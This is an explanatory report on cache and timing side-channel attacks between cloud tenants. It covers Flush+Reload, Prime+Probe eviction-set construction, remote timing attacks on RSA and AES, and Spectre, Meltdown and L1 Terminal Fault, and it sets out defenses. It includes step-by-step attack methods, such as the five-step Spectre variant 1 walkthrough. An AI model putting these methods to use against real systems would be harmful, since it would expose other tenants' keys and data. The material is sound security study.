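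Flush+Reload needs memory shared between the attacker and the victim, and an instruction that flushes that memory from the cache. A provider can't remove the instruction from processors it has already bought, but it can turn off page deduplication, the hypervisor setting that lets virtual machines share identical pages of memory. Yarom and Falkner recommended that public clouds do so.

VMware, a large maker of hypervisors, stopped merging identical memory pages between virtual machines by default, but still merged them within each one. Broadcom's *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* describes the change as a precaution. VMware rated the danger as "very small in real world conditions" because researchers had extracted AES keys only in very specific setups. Administrators could turn sharing back on for all virtual machines or for chosen groups.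 A US military security guide for a later version of the software, reproduced by the security company Tenable, still requires sharing between virtual machines to be off.

The Register's *VMware finds new post-paranoia RAM-saving tricks* (2015) warned that hosts might need more memory with deduplication turned off. How much more depends on what the tenants have in common. Suppose a host runs 20 virtual machines with the same operating system, and one gigabyte of memory is identical in all of them. Deduplication stores that gigabyte once instead of 20 times, so turning it off uses 19 more gigabytes. If every tenant runs different software, turning it off uses almost no extra memory. Yarom and Falkner did not recommend ending all page sharing. Programs on the same operating system also share common libraries, and storing a separate copy for each program would greatly increase memory use.

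Zhao and colleagues note that another team once used Flush+Reload against a fellow tenant on a commercial cloud, but that the technique no longer works between tenants on modern clouds.

### Prime+Probe without a shared core

*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues, 2015) showed that attackers needed neither shared memory nor a shared core. Their attack used Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, which all of a processor's cores share.

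An attacker could observe a victim's activity through the last-level cache even though the small caches in the victim's core handled most of its accesses. In Intel processors of the time, the last-level cache was inclusive, meaning that it held a copy of everything in the smaller caches. When it evicted a line, the processor removed that line from the smaller caches too. An attacker who filled a last-level set could therefore remove the victim's code from the core's small caches, and the victim's next use of that code would show up in the last-level cache.

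To fill a particular cache set, the attacker needs an eviction set, a group of their own addresses that all map to that cache set. A cache set with 12 slots needs at least 12 such addresses. They are hard to find because programs use virtual addresses, the last-level cache uses physical ones, and the translation between them preserves only an address's position within its page. In a standard four-kilobyte page, that position is the lowest 12 bits of the address, but the set number also depends on the next five. Liu and colleagues used two-megabyte pages, in which the position includes every bit that determines the set number.

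The researchers still didn't know which slice of the cache an address belonged to, because Intel doesn't publish the hash that determines it, so they found out by experiment. The attacker loads a test line, reads a group of other addresses, and times the test line again. If it now loads slowly, the group contains enough addresses from the same set and slice to evict it. The attacker then removes addresses from the group one at a time to find which ones are needed to evict the line.

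The attacker must also find the set that holds the victim's squaring code. Liu and colleagues watched one set after another for the squaring code's pattern of short bursts of activity, separated by a pause of about six time slots after a 0 and 16 or 17 after a 1. GnuPG's code is public, so an attacker can look up where the squaring code sits within its page. That reduced the number of sets to search by a factor of 64.

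The attack recovered keys from older versions of GnuPG within seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues report that the 2012 attack on a shared core needed six hours of constant decryption. The newest GnuPG used the same routine for squaring and multiplying, so the order of operations no longer revealed the key, but it used several key bits at a time to choose which precomputed number to read from a table. Recovering a key from this version took 12 minutes of measurements on a desktop and 27 on a server, followed by about ten minutes of work by an expert. Flush+Reload could not have monitored the table, because it was in the victim's private memory and moved with every decryption.

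The table below compares the two techniques. It draws partly on lecture slides from TU Graz (2025) and *Cache Side Channel Attack Exploitability And Countermeasures* (Irazoqui, 2017).

| | Prime+Probe | Flush+Reload |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can tell apart | Cache sets, each used by many different lines | Single cache lines |
| Noise | High, because any program that uses the set looks like the victim | Low |
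| Shared memory | Not needed | Needed |
| Flush instruction | Not needed | Needed |
| Preparation | The attacker must build eviction sets | The attacker must share the right page |
| What it can observe | Code and data, including private data that moves | Code and fixed data in shared pages |

Flush+Reload is the better attack, but providers could disable it with one setting. Prime+Probe needs only a shared cache, which is much harder for providers to give up. Liu and colleagues had tested it only in the laboratory, so it was unclear whether it would work amid the noise of a real cloud.

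### From Amazon EC2 to Google Cloud Run

In work published in 2016, İnci and colleagues used Prime+Probe on the last-level cache to extract RSA keys on Amazon EC2. Like Liu and colleagues, they relied on large pages and an inclusive cache. They had also reverse-engineered the hash that assigns addresses to cache slices. Irazoqui points out that an attacker who rents a whole virtual machine runs their own operating system and can therefore use precise timers and large pages.

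Later changes to cloud hardware and products ruled out this version of the attack. Intel's server processors stopped using inclusive last-level caches, and serverless products such as Google Cloud Run gave customers short-lived containers without large pages. AWS's security documentation described Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical, according to Zhao and colleagues, who carried out the attack on Cloud Run in 2024. They controlled both the attacker's and the victim's containers and had already worked out how to place the two on one host.

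The new cache design was a minor obstacle. Evicting a line from a non-inclusive cache no longer removes it from the victim's core, but the processor still has to track which core holds which line. It does this with a directory called the snoop filter, which has the same sets and slices as the last-level cache, with 12 slots per set. When the directory evicts an entry, the processor removes the corresponding line from the core's own cache. An attacker can therefore remove the victim's line by filling its set in the directory.

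### Why the victim's code was vulnerable

The victim signed messages with ECDSA, a standard method for digital signatures, using version 1.0.1e of the OpenSSL library. Each ECDSA signature requires a fresh secret number k, called a nonce. The signature contains two numbers, r and s, with

s = (z + r × d) / k,

where z comes from the message, d is the private key, and all arithmetic is modulo a public number. An observer knows r, s and z. If they also learn k, they can calculate the private key as d = (s × k − z) / r. Learning some of the bits of k for several signatures can be enough as well.

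This version of OpenSSL processes the nonce one bit at a time. Unlike square-and-multiply, it performs the same two operations, an addition and a doubling, whether the bit is 0 or 1, so an attacker can learn nothing about the bits from the total running time. But the program contains two copies of the instructions that call these operations, each with different inputs, and it chooses between them with an "if" statement. The copies are on different cache lines, so an attacker can tell from the cache which one ran.

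The line that contains the "if" statement also contains part of the copy for 1. The program uses this line at the start of every bit, and again halfway through if the bit is 1. An attacker who watches the line's cache set sees one access for a 0 and two for a 1. To check their results, the researchers added code that recorded the true bits. This shifted the program in memory, and in their recordings the extra access marked a 0 instead.

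### Building eviction sets in a noisy cloud

Without large pages, the attacker doesn't know five of the bits that determine an address's set. This leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible sets in each of the processor's 28 slices, or 896 in total. On average, one in 896 candidate addresses maps to the set the attacker wants.

To find these addresses, the attacker repeatedly tests whether a group of candidates evicts a test line. Another tenant may evict the line during the test and spoil the result. Zhao and colleagues measured 11.5 background accesses per millisecond on Cloud Run. At that rate, about 53 accesses occur during a test that reads candidates one after another for 4.6 milliseconds. Reading many candidates in parallel shortens the test to 0.135 milliseconds, but only about 18% of these shorter tests run undisturbed.

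The best existing method succeeded 98.8% of the time on a quiet laboratory machine and 56% of the time on Cloud Run, where an attempt took 0.512 seconds on average. It did no better between 3 and 5 a.m. An attacker who knows nothing about where the victim's code is located needs eviction sets for all 57,344 sets, which would take

57,344 × 0.512 seconds / 0.56 ≈ 52,400 seconds,

or 14.6 hours. Cloud Run stops a request after at most one hour, and the victim's container may disappear sooner.

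Two improvements made the search much faster. The first uses the second-level cache, where some of the same address bits determine an address's set as in the last-level cache. Two addresses in different second-level sets can't share a last-level set, so the attacker can discard 15 of every 16 candidates after a quick test in the smaller cache. This filtering alone raised the existing method's success rate to 97.7% and cut its average time to 27 milliseconds.

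The second improvement is a binary search. The attacker lists the remaining candidates and looks for the shortest stretch from the start of the list that evicts the test line. They try the first half of the list. If that evicts the line, they try the first quarter, and otherwise the first three quarters, and so on. The last address in the shortest successful stretch must belong in the wanted set. The attacker moves it to the front and searches for the next one. With about 2,000 candidates, each search takes around 11 tests.

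Together, these methods built eviction sets for the entire cache in 2.4 minutes on average, with a median success rate of 99.1%. An attacker who knows where the vulnerable line sits within its page needs only 896 eviction sets, which took about three seconds to build.

### Finding the right set by its frequency

The attacker now has to find out which of these sets contains the victim's line. Counting accesses doesn't help in a noisy cloud. In one pair of 0.1-millisecond recordings, the correct set showed 50 accesses and a wrong one showed 48.

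The victim's accesses are regular, however, while those of other tenants mostly are not. The victim needed about 9,700 processor cycles for each bit. When the program also used the line halfway through, the accesses were 4,850 cycles apart. On a processor running at two billion cycles per second, that corresponds to a frequency of

2,000,000,000 / 4,850 ≈ 410,000 accesses per second.

Zhao and colleagues used a standard signal-processing technique to measure how strongly the activity in each cache set repeated at different frequencies. Unlike the wrong set, the correct one had a clear peak at 0.41 megahertz and others at multiples of that frequency. A classifier trained on these patterns found the right set in 94.1% of attempts, in 6.1 seconds on average, when the attacker knew the line's position within its page. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and took about three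 minutes.

To read the nonce, the attacker must also refill the set quickly enough to catch the next access. Two versions of an earlier technique took about 2,800 and 6,000 cycles to do this. The slower one could not keep up with accesses 4,850 cycles apart, and the faster one often failed to prepare the set correctly. Zhao and colleagues instead read all the set's lines in parallel, which cut the refill time to about 1,100 cycles. In a test with accesses 2,000 cycles apart, their method detected 84% of them, compared with 15% and 6% for the two earlier versions.

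The researchers tried the complete attack on 52 pairs of containers and found a signal in 47. They recorded ten signatures from each of those victims and recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits, with an average of 68%. About 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. Once the attacker and victim shared a host, the attack took 19 seconds on average, including the time to build the eviction sets.

Recovering 81% of a 571-bit nonce like the victim's yields about 463 bits, of which about 14 would be wrong. The researchers did not go on to calculate a private key, which requires combining partial nonces from several signatures and coping with the errors. The OpenSSL version was also long out of date, and they chose it only to demonstrate their methods. The attack nevertheless shows that noise and short-lived containers do not by themselves protect a tenant whose code takes a different path depending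 on whether each bit of a secret is 0 or 1. Rewriting the code to use the same cache lines for both values would remove this signal, and dividing the cache between tenants would keep an attacker from measuring it.

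## Timing a server over the network

The placement and cache attacks described so far need a program running on the victim's machine. A remote timing attacker only needs to send requests to a server and measure how long the answers take, so giving each tenant separate hardware doesn't prevent the attack. Most users of an AI service have the same kind of access. Each request yields one measurement, the total response time, and the part that depends on a secret may be a tiny fraction of it.

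In 1996 Kocher showed that precise timings could reveal the keys in small devices such as smartcards. Servers seemed safe because they ran many programs at once, which would hide small differences in decryption time.

### An RSA key from a web server

In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, Brumley and Boneh (2003) extracted a web server's private key over Stanford's campus network. The server was half a mile away, behind three routers, and used the OpenSSL 0.9.7 library to decrypt messages with RSA.

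An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who learns q, the smaller prime, can work out the private key. To save time, OpenSSL decrypts a number g by doing the arithmetic separately for p and q, which makes the running time depend on q.

After each multiplication, OpenSSL uses a shortcut called Montgomery reduction to shrink the product. If the result is still larger than q, the program subtracts q once more. The chance of this extra step is

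(g mod q) / 2R,

where g mod q is the remainder after dividing g by q, and R is a fixed power of two larger than q. If q is 0.8 × R, the chance is almost 40% for a g just below q and almost zero for a g just above it. Extra subtractions therefore make decryption slower just below q.

A second effect works in the opposite direction. OpenSSL had a fast multiplication routine for numbers of equal length and a slower one for numbers of unequal length. When g is just above q, the remainder g mod q is short, so the program mostly uses the slow routine. The extra subtractions dominated for about the first 32 bits of q and the choice of routine for most of the rest, but in both cases the time changes abruptly at q.

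The attacker uses this jump to find q one bit at a time, from left to right. For each bit, they time the decryption of two guesses. The low guess is the bits found so far followed by zeros, and the high guess is the same except that the next bit is 1. If the times are close, both guesses are below q and the next bit is 1. If the times differ clearly, q lies between the guesses and the next bit is 0.

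Suppose q is 181, or 10110101 in binary, and the attacker has found the first three bits, 101. The guesses are 160 (10100000) and 176 (10110000). Both are below 181, so their times are close and the fourth bit is 1. The next guesses are 176 and 184 (10111000). Now 181 lies between them, so the times differ and the fifth bit is 0.

The attacker sends each guess in place of the encrypted random number that a browser normally sends when it opens a secure connection. The server decrypts the guess, finds the result invalid, and returns an error. The attacker never sees the decrypted number and needs only to measure how long the error takes to arrive.

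The difference was too small to see in one request, so Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighboring values for each guess, seven times each. The real q had 512 bits, but a known algorithm can calculate the second half from the first, so they needed only 256 bits. The total was

2 guesses × 400 values × 7 repetitions × 256 bits = 1,433,600 queries,

which took about two hours, or five milliseconds per query. The researchers put the timing difference at about 0.05% of the execution time, which works out to at most 2.5 microseconds per query.

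The number of queries the attack needed varied with details unrelated to the key. When the researchers compiled OpenSSL without optimizations, fewer than 359,000 queries were enough. Adding six no-op instructions to a test program reversed the direction of the timing difference for one bit. A timing test on one build of a program therefore reveals little about the next build. Acıiçmez, Schindler and Koç (2005) later improved the attack's efficiency more than tenfold by also using the multiplications with which OpenSSL fills a table before the main calculation.

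Brumley and Boneh recommended a defense called blinding. Before decrypting g, the server multiplies it by an encrypted random number, and afterwards it divides the random number out. The decryption time then depends on a number that the attacker doesn't know and that changes with every request. Both guesses take the same time on average, so repeating the measurement doesn't help. Blinding slowed decryption by 2% to 10% and defeated the attack in the researchers' test. OpenSSL turned it on by default starting with version 0.9.7b.

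### How many measurements an attacker needs

Network delays vary from one request to the next, which engineers call jitter. Suppose the response times have a standard deviation of s, and the secret changes the average by d. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the noise to s / √n. For the noise to be no larger than the difference, the attacker needs

n ≈ (s / d)².

An attacker who compares average response times needs about 5.4 × (σ/Δ)² measurements of each case to tell which is slower with 95% accuracy, where σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement and Δ is the true difference between the averages. Halving that difference quadruples the number of measurements needed.

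If jitter is one millisecond and the timing difference is one microsecond, s / d is 1,000, so the attacker needs about 5.4 million measurements of each case. At 200 requests a second, that takes 15 hours. With the same jitter and a difference of 10 milliseconds, s / d is 0.1, and one measurement of each case is enough. A language-model service can produce differences this large when it finds a long prompt in its cache.

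The formula is only a rough guide, because network delays have a long tail of very slow responses that distort the average. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007) designed filters that reduce the effect of jitter, so that an attacker could measure events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and 100 nanoseconds on a local network. Their best method, the box test, compares the faster responses in each set because jitter affects them less.

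In *Time and Time Again*, Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026) used the box test on requests sent from their university to servers in a nearby Google data center. The table compares the number of requests they needed for a 95% success rate with the number the formula gives when scaled from their 25-microsecond result.

| Time difference | Requests needed | Requests according to the formula |
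|---|---|---|
| 500 microseconds | 32 | 26 |
| 250 microseconds | 66 | 103 |
| 100 microseconds | 1,089 | 646 |
| 75 microseconds | 848 | 1,149 |
| 50 microseconds | 2,944 | 2,584 |
| 25 microseconds | 10,337 | 10,337 (starting point) |
| 10 microseconds | More than 100,000 | 64,606 |

The formula is accurate to within a factor of two from 25 to 500 microseconds. At 10 microseconds, it overestimates the attacker's ability. Real jitter changes over time, so very long measurements can pick up network drifts larger than the signal. The smallest difference the researchers could detect this way was within the range Crosby and colleagues reported 19 years earlier.

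### What random delay does

A server can add its own noise by waiting a random time before each answer. If this delay has a standard deviation of r and is independent of everything else, the total noise becomes √(s² + r²). The number of measurements therefore grows by a factor of

1 + (r / s)².

A random delay chosen evenly between 0 and 20 milliseconds has a standard deviation of about 5.8 milliseconds. If jitter is one millisecond, adding this delay means the attacker needs about 34 times as many measurements. The attacker then needs about 185 million measurements of each case to detect a difference of one microsecond, but only about two to detect a difference of 10 milliseconds. The delay also makes users wait an average of 10 milliseconds longer.

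Random delay makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the average times still differ by d. The attacker may not need the average. A delay can only slow a response down, so the fastest responses in a large sample come from requests that got almost no delay, and they still show the difference. Blinding also makes response times vary at random, but it removes the difference between the averages.

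The other way to remove the difference is to make every response take the same time. Brumley and Boneh considered rounding all decryption times up to a fixed unit, but warned that information can still leak unless every decryption takes as long as the slowest one. They also considered always performing the extra subtraction and discarding the result when it isn't needed. But a compiler might delete that step because the program never uses the result. Programmers of cryptographic libraries have since developed constant-time code, a stricter way to remove such differences.

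Limiting the number of requests makes random delay more useful. With jitter of one millisecond, an attacker who gets only 500 measurements of each case can detect a difference as small as about 0.1 milliseconds. Adding the 20-millisecond delay raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.6 milliseconds. But an attacker who can combine measurements from many machines can easily get around a limit on each internet address.

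### Bernstein's attack on AES

In 2005 Bernstein published an attack that recovered a server's AES key from the total time of its encryptions. The server used the table-based form of AES, in which each table index in the first round is a message byte XORed with a key byte. When the US standards agency NIST chose AES as the national encryption standard, it had described table lookups as not vulnerable to timing attacks.

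Some table indexes take slightly longer to look up on average, because other activity on the machine tends to push the same table lines out of the cache. In Bernstein's method, the attacker first measures this pattern on an identical server with a known key, then times the target and looks for the key byte that makes the two patterns match. Suppose the slowest index on the reference server is 01001101, and the target is slowest when the message byte is 00011111. The key byte is probably 01010010, the XOR of the two. In practice the attacker compares the times for all 256 values, because the time for a single value is too noisy. Bernstein's timings determined 105 of the 128 key bits, and he found the rest by searching the remaining 2²³ (about 8.4 million) possible keys.

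Cryptographers disagreed about how widely the result applied. In the mailing-list message *AES cache timing attack*, Gutmann (2005) objected that Bernstein had written the target server specially to answer the attacker's queries. Servers using TLS or SSH, the standard protocols for secure connections, would close the connection on receiving such a query. Bernstein answered a related criticism by pointing out that the attacker needed only to know the messages, not choose them, and might even need only the encrypted messages.

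Another weakness, Tromer and colleagues note, is that the timing code ran on the attacked computer, so network jitter did not affect the measurements. This was also the competing method that found no signal on their encrypted disk after ten hours. They add that the attack needs reference timings taken under a known key on an identical machine, which an attacker often can't obtain. Atici, Yilmaz and Savas (2016), in *Remote Cache-Timing Attack without Learning Phase*, called this requirement the attack's major drawback and proposed a way to avoid it.

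The noise remains even without the reference machine. In *Remote cache-timing attacks against AES*, Saraswat, Feldman and Kune (2014) estimated from a month-long experiment that Bernstein's technique would need about four billion samples and their own version about two billion. Collecting two billion samples in 30 days takes about 770 requests a second, all with the same key. Bernstein's attack showed that ordinary AES code leaks its key through its running time, but the evidence that anyone could exploit this across the internet remained weak.

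### Taking the network out of the measurement

Instead of collecting more samples, an attacker can reduce s. Van Goethem and colleagues did this in 2020 with what they called timeless timing attacks. The attacker packs two requests so that they reach the server together, and the server processes them in parallel. If the trip takes time T and the two requests need processing times P₁ and P₂, then

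(T + P₁) − (T + P₂) = P₁ − P₂.

The network travel time cancels out, so the attacker only has to see which answer the server sends first. The remaining noise comes from the server. The Hacker News (2020) reported that the technique works regardless of how congested the network is. It requires a protocol that handles several requests at once, such as HTTP/2. A content delivery network in front of the server can bring back some jitter, because the two requests then have to travel from it to the server.

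Vanderlinden and colleagues found another way to remove network delay from the measurement, for servers that process requests one after another. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, allows a server to attach a timestamp to every packet. The server acknowledges a request as soon as it arrives and sends the answer when it has finished. Subtracting the acknowledgement's timestamp from the answer's gives the processing time, however long the packets take to travel.

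Most servers' timestamps count whole milliseconds, but they can reveal much smaller timing differences. Requests arrive at random moments between clock ticks, so a 50-microsecond delay pushes the response past the next tick about 5% of the time. The chance of this happening at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% after 59 requests. In the experiment, 47 requests were enough, compared with 2,944 when measuring response times.

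To detect smaller differences, the attacker can send many requests together and time the whole group. If each takes 10 microseconds longer, a group of 100 takes a millisecond longer. With groups of this size, the researchers detected a 10-microsecond difference using 500 requests. A Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code, likewise amplified a small difference until it was measurable from outside.

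Because network delays no longer affect the measurements, attackers can also combine measurements from different places. The researchers tested this on an SSH server that banned an address for a day after five failed logins. With thirty attempts spread over several machines, they could tell with 95% accuracy whether a username existed. They estimate that 88% of web servers may be vulnerable to the basic method. The three large content delivery networks they tested did not pass on the original server's timestamps, so an attacker would have to find that server and contact it directly.

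### Lucky Thirteen, in 2013 and 2026

Lucky Thirteen, which AlFardan and Paterson published in 2013, exploits the way some versions of TLS check a message. In one encryption mode, the sender adds an authentication code and some padding, and the last byte gives the padding's length. The receiver decrypts the message and removes the padding before checking the code, so it has to rely on the last byte before it can detect tampering. That byte determines how much data the receiver checks, and therefore how long the check takes.

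An attacker who can intercept the traffic alters an encrypted message in various ways and measures how long the receiver takes to report an error. The timings reveal the value of a secret byte. Each error normally ends the connection, so the attacker needs the victim to send the same secret over many connections, as a web browser does with login cookies.

Thirteen years after the original attack, Vanderlinden and colleagues found the same kind of leak in Intel's Embedded Linux Library. They ran the vulnerable program on an Amazon server in California and attacked it from the United Kingdom. They could distinguish two values of a byte when the processing times differed by about one microsecond. When the difference was about 150 nanoseconds, the success rate with more than 50,000 samples was above 50%, but they did not determine how far above.

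The researchers had turned on microsecond timestamps, which hardly any public servers use. They also only distinguished between two known candidates and did not recover an unknown password or cookie. The experiment shows that a one-microsecond leak can be measured across an ocean, but under conditions that favor the attacker.

### What decided whether an attack worked

RSA was a better target than AES partly because its calculations take much longer, so small variations in them add up to a larger time difference. A web server also uses the same RSA key for every visitor, which let Brumley and Boneh combine 1.4 million measurements. TLS creates a new AES key for each connection, so someone who opens a million connections to collect Bernstein's timings measures a million different keys, and averaging the timings reveals none of them. Lucky Thirteen avoids this problem because the secret it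 recovers is in the message, which can stay the same when the key changes.

A timing attack also depends on how much control the attacker has over the request. Brumley and Boneh could choose numbers on either side of a suspected value of q, so each comparison tested one bit. Blinding removed that control, even though the server's arithmetic still did not run in constant time. An attacker using a language-model service chooses their whole prompt and can usually resend it, but the secret may be another person's prompt, which that person might send only once. In that case, the attacker can repeat the measurement only if the service keeps some trace of the secret prompt, such as an entry in a shared cache.

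## How speculative execution leaks memory between tenants

Before 2018, cache attacks revealed which addresses a victim used and when, so an attacker could learn a key only if the victim's code used the key to choose a cache line. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that read the contents of memory. The attacker chooses an address and gets the processor to load the byte stored there, then use that byte to pick a cache line. The attacker thus creates the secret-dependent access that earlier attackers had to find in the victim's program.

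Both attacks exploit speculative execution, which processors use to avoid waiting for data. If a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't yet arrived from main memory, the processor guesses the step, saves a copy of its registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on) and continues along the guessed path. If the guess was right, it keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the registers and discards the work. The discarded instructions are called transient.

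*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated that a processor discards the results of a wrong guess but doesn't restore the cache. A line that a transient instruction loaded stays there, and an attacker can find it with the timing methods used in earlier cache attacks. Processor designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the program never receives the discarded results.

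### Spectre variant 1: past the bounds check

A program that uses a number from an untrusted caller to look something up should first check that the number is in range. Suppose a function holds a list of 16 bytes called "data" and a larger table, and contains these two lines:

    if x < size:
        y = table[data[x] × 256]

The list starts at address 1,000, and a secret byte with the value 83 is stored at address 5,000. If a caller supplies x = 4,000, data[x] would be the secret byte. The check prevents this, because 4,000 is not less than 16. The attack gets around the check in five steps:

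1. **Train.** The attacker calls the function several times with valid values of x. The processor's branch predictor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. **Prepare.** The attacker makes sure that neither "size" nor the table is in the cache.
3. **Run past the bound.** The attacker calls the function with x = 4,000. While "size" is on its way from main memory, the processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret, 83.
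4. **Encode.** Still on the guessed path, the processor reads the table at position 83 × 256 = 21,248, which loads that line into the cache. Then "size" arrives, and the processor discards the results.
5. **Read.** The attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible positions. Only position 21,248 is fast, so the secret is 83.

Multiplying by 256 puts each possible value on a different cache line. If the attacker can't read the table directly, they can use Prime+Probe to see which cache set has changed. They can also call the function again with a valid x and time the call, which tends to be faster if data[x] equals the secret.

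On a laptop, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes of memory per second with unoptimized code. At that speed, copying a 2,048-bit key takes about 26 milliseconds once the attacker knows where it is. The attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the table lookup. The researchers found the vulnerability on several generations of Intel processors, including one in a Google cloud server, and on AMD's Ryzen. A version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, read private memory from the Chrome browser process that ran it.

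Variant 1 can reach only memory that the victim program could read. The victim must also contain suitable code and accept a number from the attacker. Hypervisors are attractive targets because they answer requests from every tenant on the host and may have access to all the tenants' memory.

### Spectre variant 2: a misdirected jump

Variant 2 exploits indirect branches instead of a bounds check. An indirect branch is a jump whose destination the program looks up as it runs. For example, a program uses one when it calls a function whose address is stored in memory. If the address is slow to arrive, the processor predicts it from the branch target buffer, a record of where recent branches went.

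On the processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, the predicted destination of an indirect branch did not depend on which program had made the earlier jumps. An attacker could therefore train the processor by jumping repeatedly to a chosen address in their own program, so that it would predict the same destination in the victim's program. At the victim's next indirect branch, the processor would transiently run whatever instructions the victim had at that address.

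The attacker picks an address where the victim already has a useful sequence of instructions, called a gadget. A gadget can be as short as two instructions. The first reads a secret and adds it to a number the attacker controls, and the second reads memory at the resulting address, which leaves a trace in the cache. The attack can work even if the victim's program is correct and never runs the gadget in normal execution.

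To test this, the researchers wrote a victim program for Windows that repeatedly computed a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a secret key combined with the start of a file. They added nothing to it to make the attack easier. They found a gadget in a system library that Windows programs share, and used it to read the victim program's memory from a separate program.

Training carried over between programs that took turns on a core and between programs that shared one through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two or more hardware threads on a core at once. The researchers saw no effect between different cores. A tenant with dedicated cores would therefore have been safe from a neighbor using this form of the attack, but not necessarily from one using variant 1 against the hypervisor.

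### Meltdown: a load ahead of its permission check

Meltdown reads the memory of the kernel, the central part of an operating system, without needing any code in the victim's program. Operating systems at the time included the kernel's memory in every program's address space, which made switching between the program and the kernel faster, but marked it as off limits. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's portion of the address space also covered all of the machine's physical memory.

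When a program tries to read a forbidden address, the processor should raise an exception, which normally ends the program. On vulnerable processors, the data could arrive before the exception took effect, and the instructions that followed could already use it. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that exploits this delay in three steps. The attacker's program reads a forbidden byte, uses it to select one of 256 pages in its own memory before the exception takes effect, and then uses Flush+Reload to find which page the processor accessed. In a demonstration of the last two steps with the value 84, only page 84 loaded quickly.

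The attack is a race between these instructions and the exception. If the processor blocks the forbidden value first, the instructions receive a zero, and the attacker tries again. The attacker also has to keep the exception from ending their program, for example by catching it.

Lipp and colleagues used Meltdown to read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, fast enough to copy 16 gigabytes in about nine hours. The attack worked on Intel processors made since 2010 and didn't rely on any operating system bug. Spectre worked on more kinds of processors, but the attacker had to tailor it to each victim's software.

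The data Meltdown exposed in a cloud depended on which memory the kernel mapped. Containers share one kernel, so a tenant in one container could read data from the others. Tenants could also read each other's data on virtual machines that used paravirtualization, an older mode of the Xen hypervisor. A virtual machine with two-stage address translation has its own kernel, which maps only the memory assigned to that machine. A program inside the machine could use Meltdown to read that kernel's secrets, but not another virtual machine's memory.

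### L1 Terminal Fault: around the hypervisor's tables

L1 Terminal Fault, which researchers also discovered in January 2018, bypasses the second stage of address translation, where the hypervisor's tables keep tenants out of each other's memory. A tenant's operating system can mark an entry in its own first-stage table as invalid, for instance when it moves the page to disk. If a program uses that entry, the translation stops and the processor raises a fault. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, explains that Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation still take the physical address left in the invalid entry and look for it in the first-level data cache. If they find the data there, they pass it to the instructions that follow, which can encode it in the cache before the fault takes effect.

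Because the translation has already stopped, the processor skips the hypervisor's tables and treats the address in the tenant's entry as a real host address. Suppose a tenant's memory occupies host addresses from 8 to 12 gigabytes and a neighbor's occupies 12 to 16. The tenant controls their own operating system, so they can set an entry's address to 13 gigabytes and mark the entry invalid. If the entry were valid, the hypervisor's tables would translate the address to somewhere in the tenant's own memory or reject it. Because the entry is invalid, the tenant can read the neighbor's data at 13 gigabytes if those data are in the first-level cache.

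On these processors, the first-level data cache usually holds only 32 kilobytes, or 512 lines, and serves a single core, so the neighbor's data are there only if something recently loaded them on that core. The neighbor may have just run there, or may be running at the same moment on the core's other hardware thread. The hypervisor can also load the data, because it runs on the core whenever it handles a request from the attacker. In a 2025 attack on Google's cloud, Hertogh and colleagues used an incomplete Spectre gadget to make the hypervisor load the data they wanted.

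Data can also leak from the small buffers that a processor uses to move values between its core and its caches. In microarchitectural data sampling, the attacker issues a load that the processor can't complete normally, and the processor transiently supplies a leftover value from one of these buffers. The attacker encodes that value in the cache and recovers it by timing cache accesses, as in Meltdown. The attacker can't freely choose which address to read, so they collect whatever passes through the buffer and search it for useful data. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) sampled the store buffer, which holds values that a program has written but the processor has not yet moved to the cache. They used an ordinary program to reconstruct data that the kernel had recently written.

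### Why constant-time code is not enough

Constant-time code keeps secrets from affecting a program's branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions, so an attacker who watches which cache lines the program uses sees the same pattern for every key. But the key still has to be in memory while the program uses it, and an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need to infer the key from the program's behavior.

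In the Windows experiment, for example, watching the cache during the hash calculation would have revealed little about the key, because standard hash functions don't use their input to choose memory addresses. Kocher and colleagues could still read the victim's memory through a gadget in a library unrelated to the hash. A flaw elsewhere in the same program, in the hypervisor or in the processor can likewise undo the protection of carefully written cryptographic code. Hertogh and colleagues targeted a web server's private key in another virtual machine's memory, and they could copy it regardless of how the server performed its calculations.

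Speculation can also break the constant-time property. Programmers establish that property for the paths a program can actually take, but a misprediction can send the processor down a path that should never occur. Suppose a cryptographic function leaves a secret in a register just before an indirect branch. If an attacker misdirects the branch to an instruction that uses that register as an address, the secret determines which cache line the processor accesses. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses against Spectre, notes that attackers can recover secrets this way even if the program accessed them only speculatively. Constant-time code still blocks ordinary cache attacks, but to protect a key from transient execution, the provider or programmer must also control what the processor can reach when it mispredicts.

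### Branch Target Reuse, September 2026

Researchers have continued to find new versions of these attacks. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), from the Amsterdam research group VUSec, describes a form of Spectre variant 2 that targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. Browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel all contain such compilers. They often replace code they no longer need, but the processor's predictions for the old code can remain after that code is gone.

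The attacker first has the compiler produce code and runs it, so the processor records the code's starting address as a branch target. The attacker then gets the compiler to delete that code and put new code in part of the same space, with a different starting point. When the branch runs again, the processor may still predict the old address, which now falls in the middle of the new code. Processors ensure that normal execution uses the new instructions, but they don't necessarily delete the old predictions.

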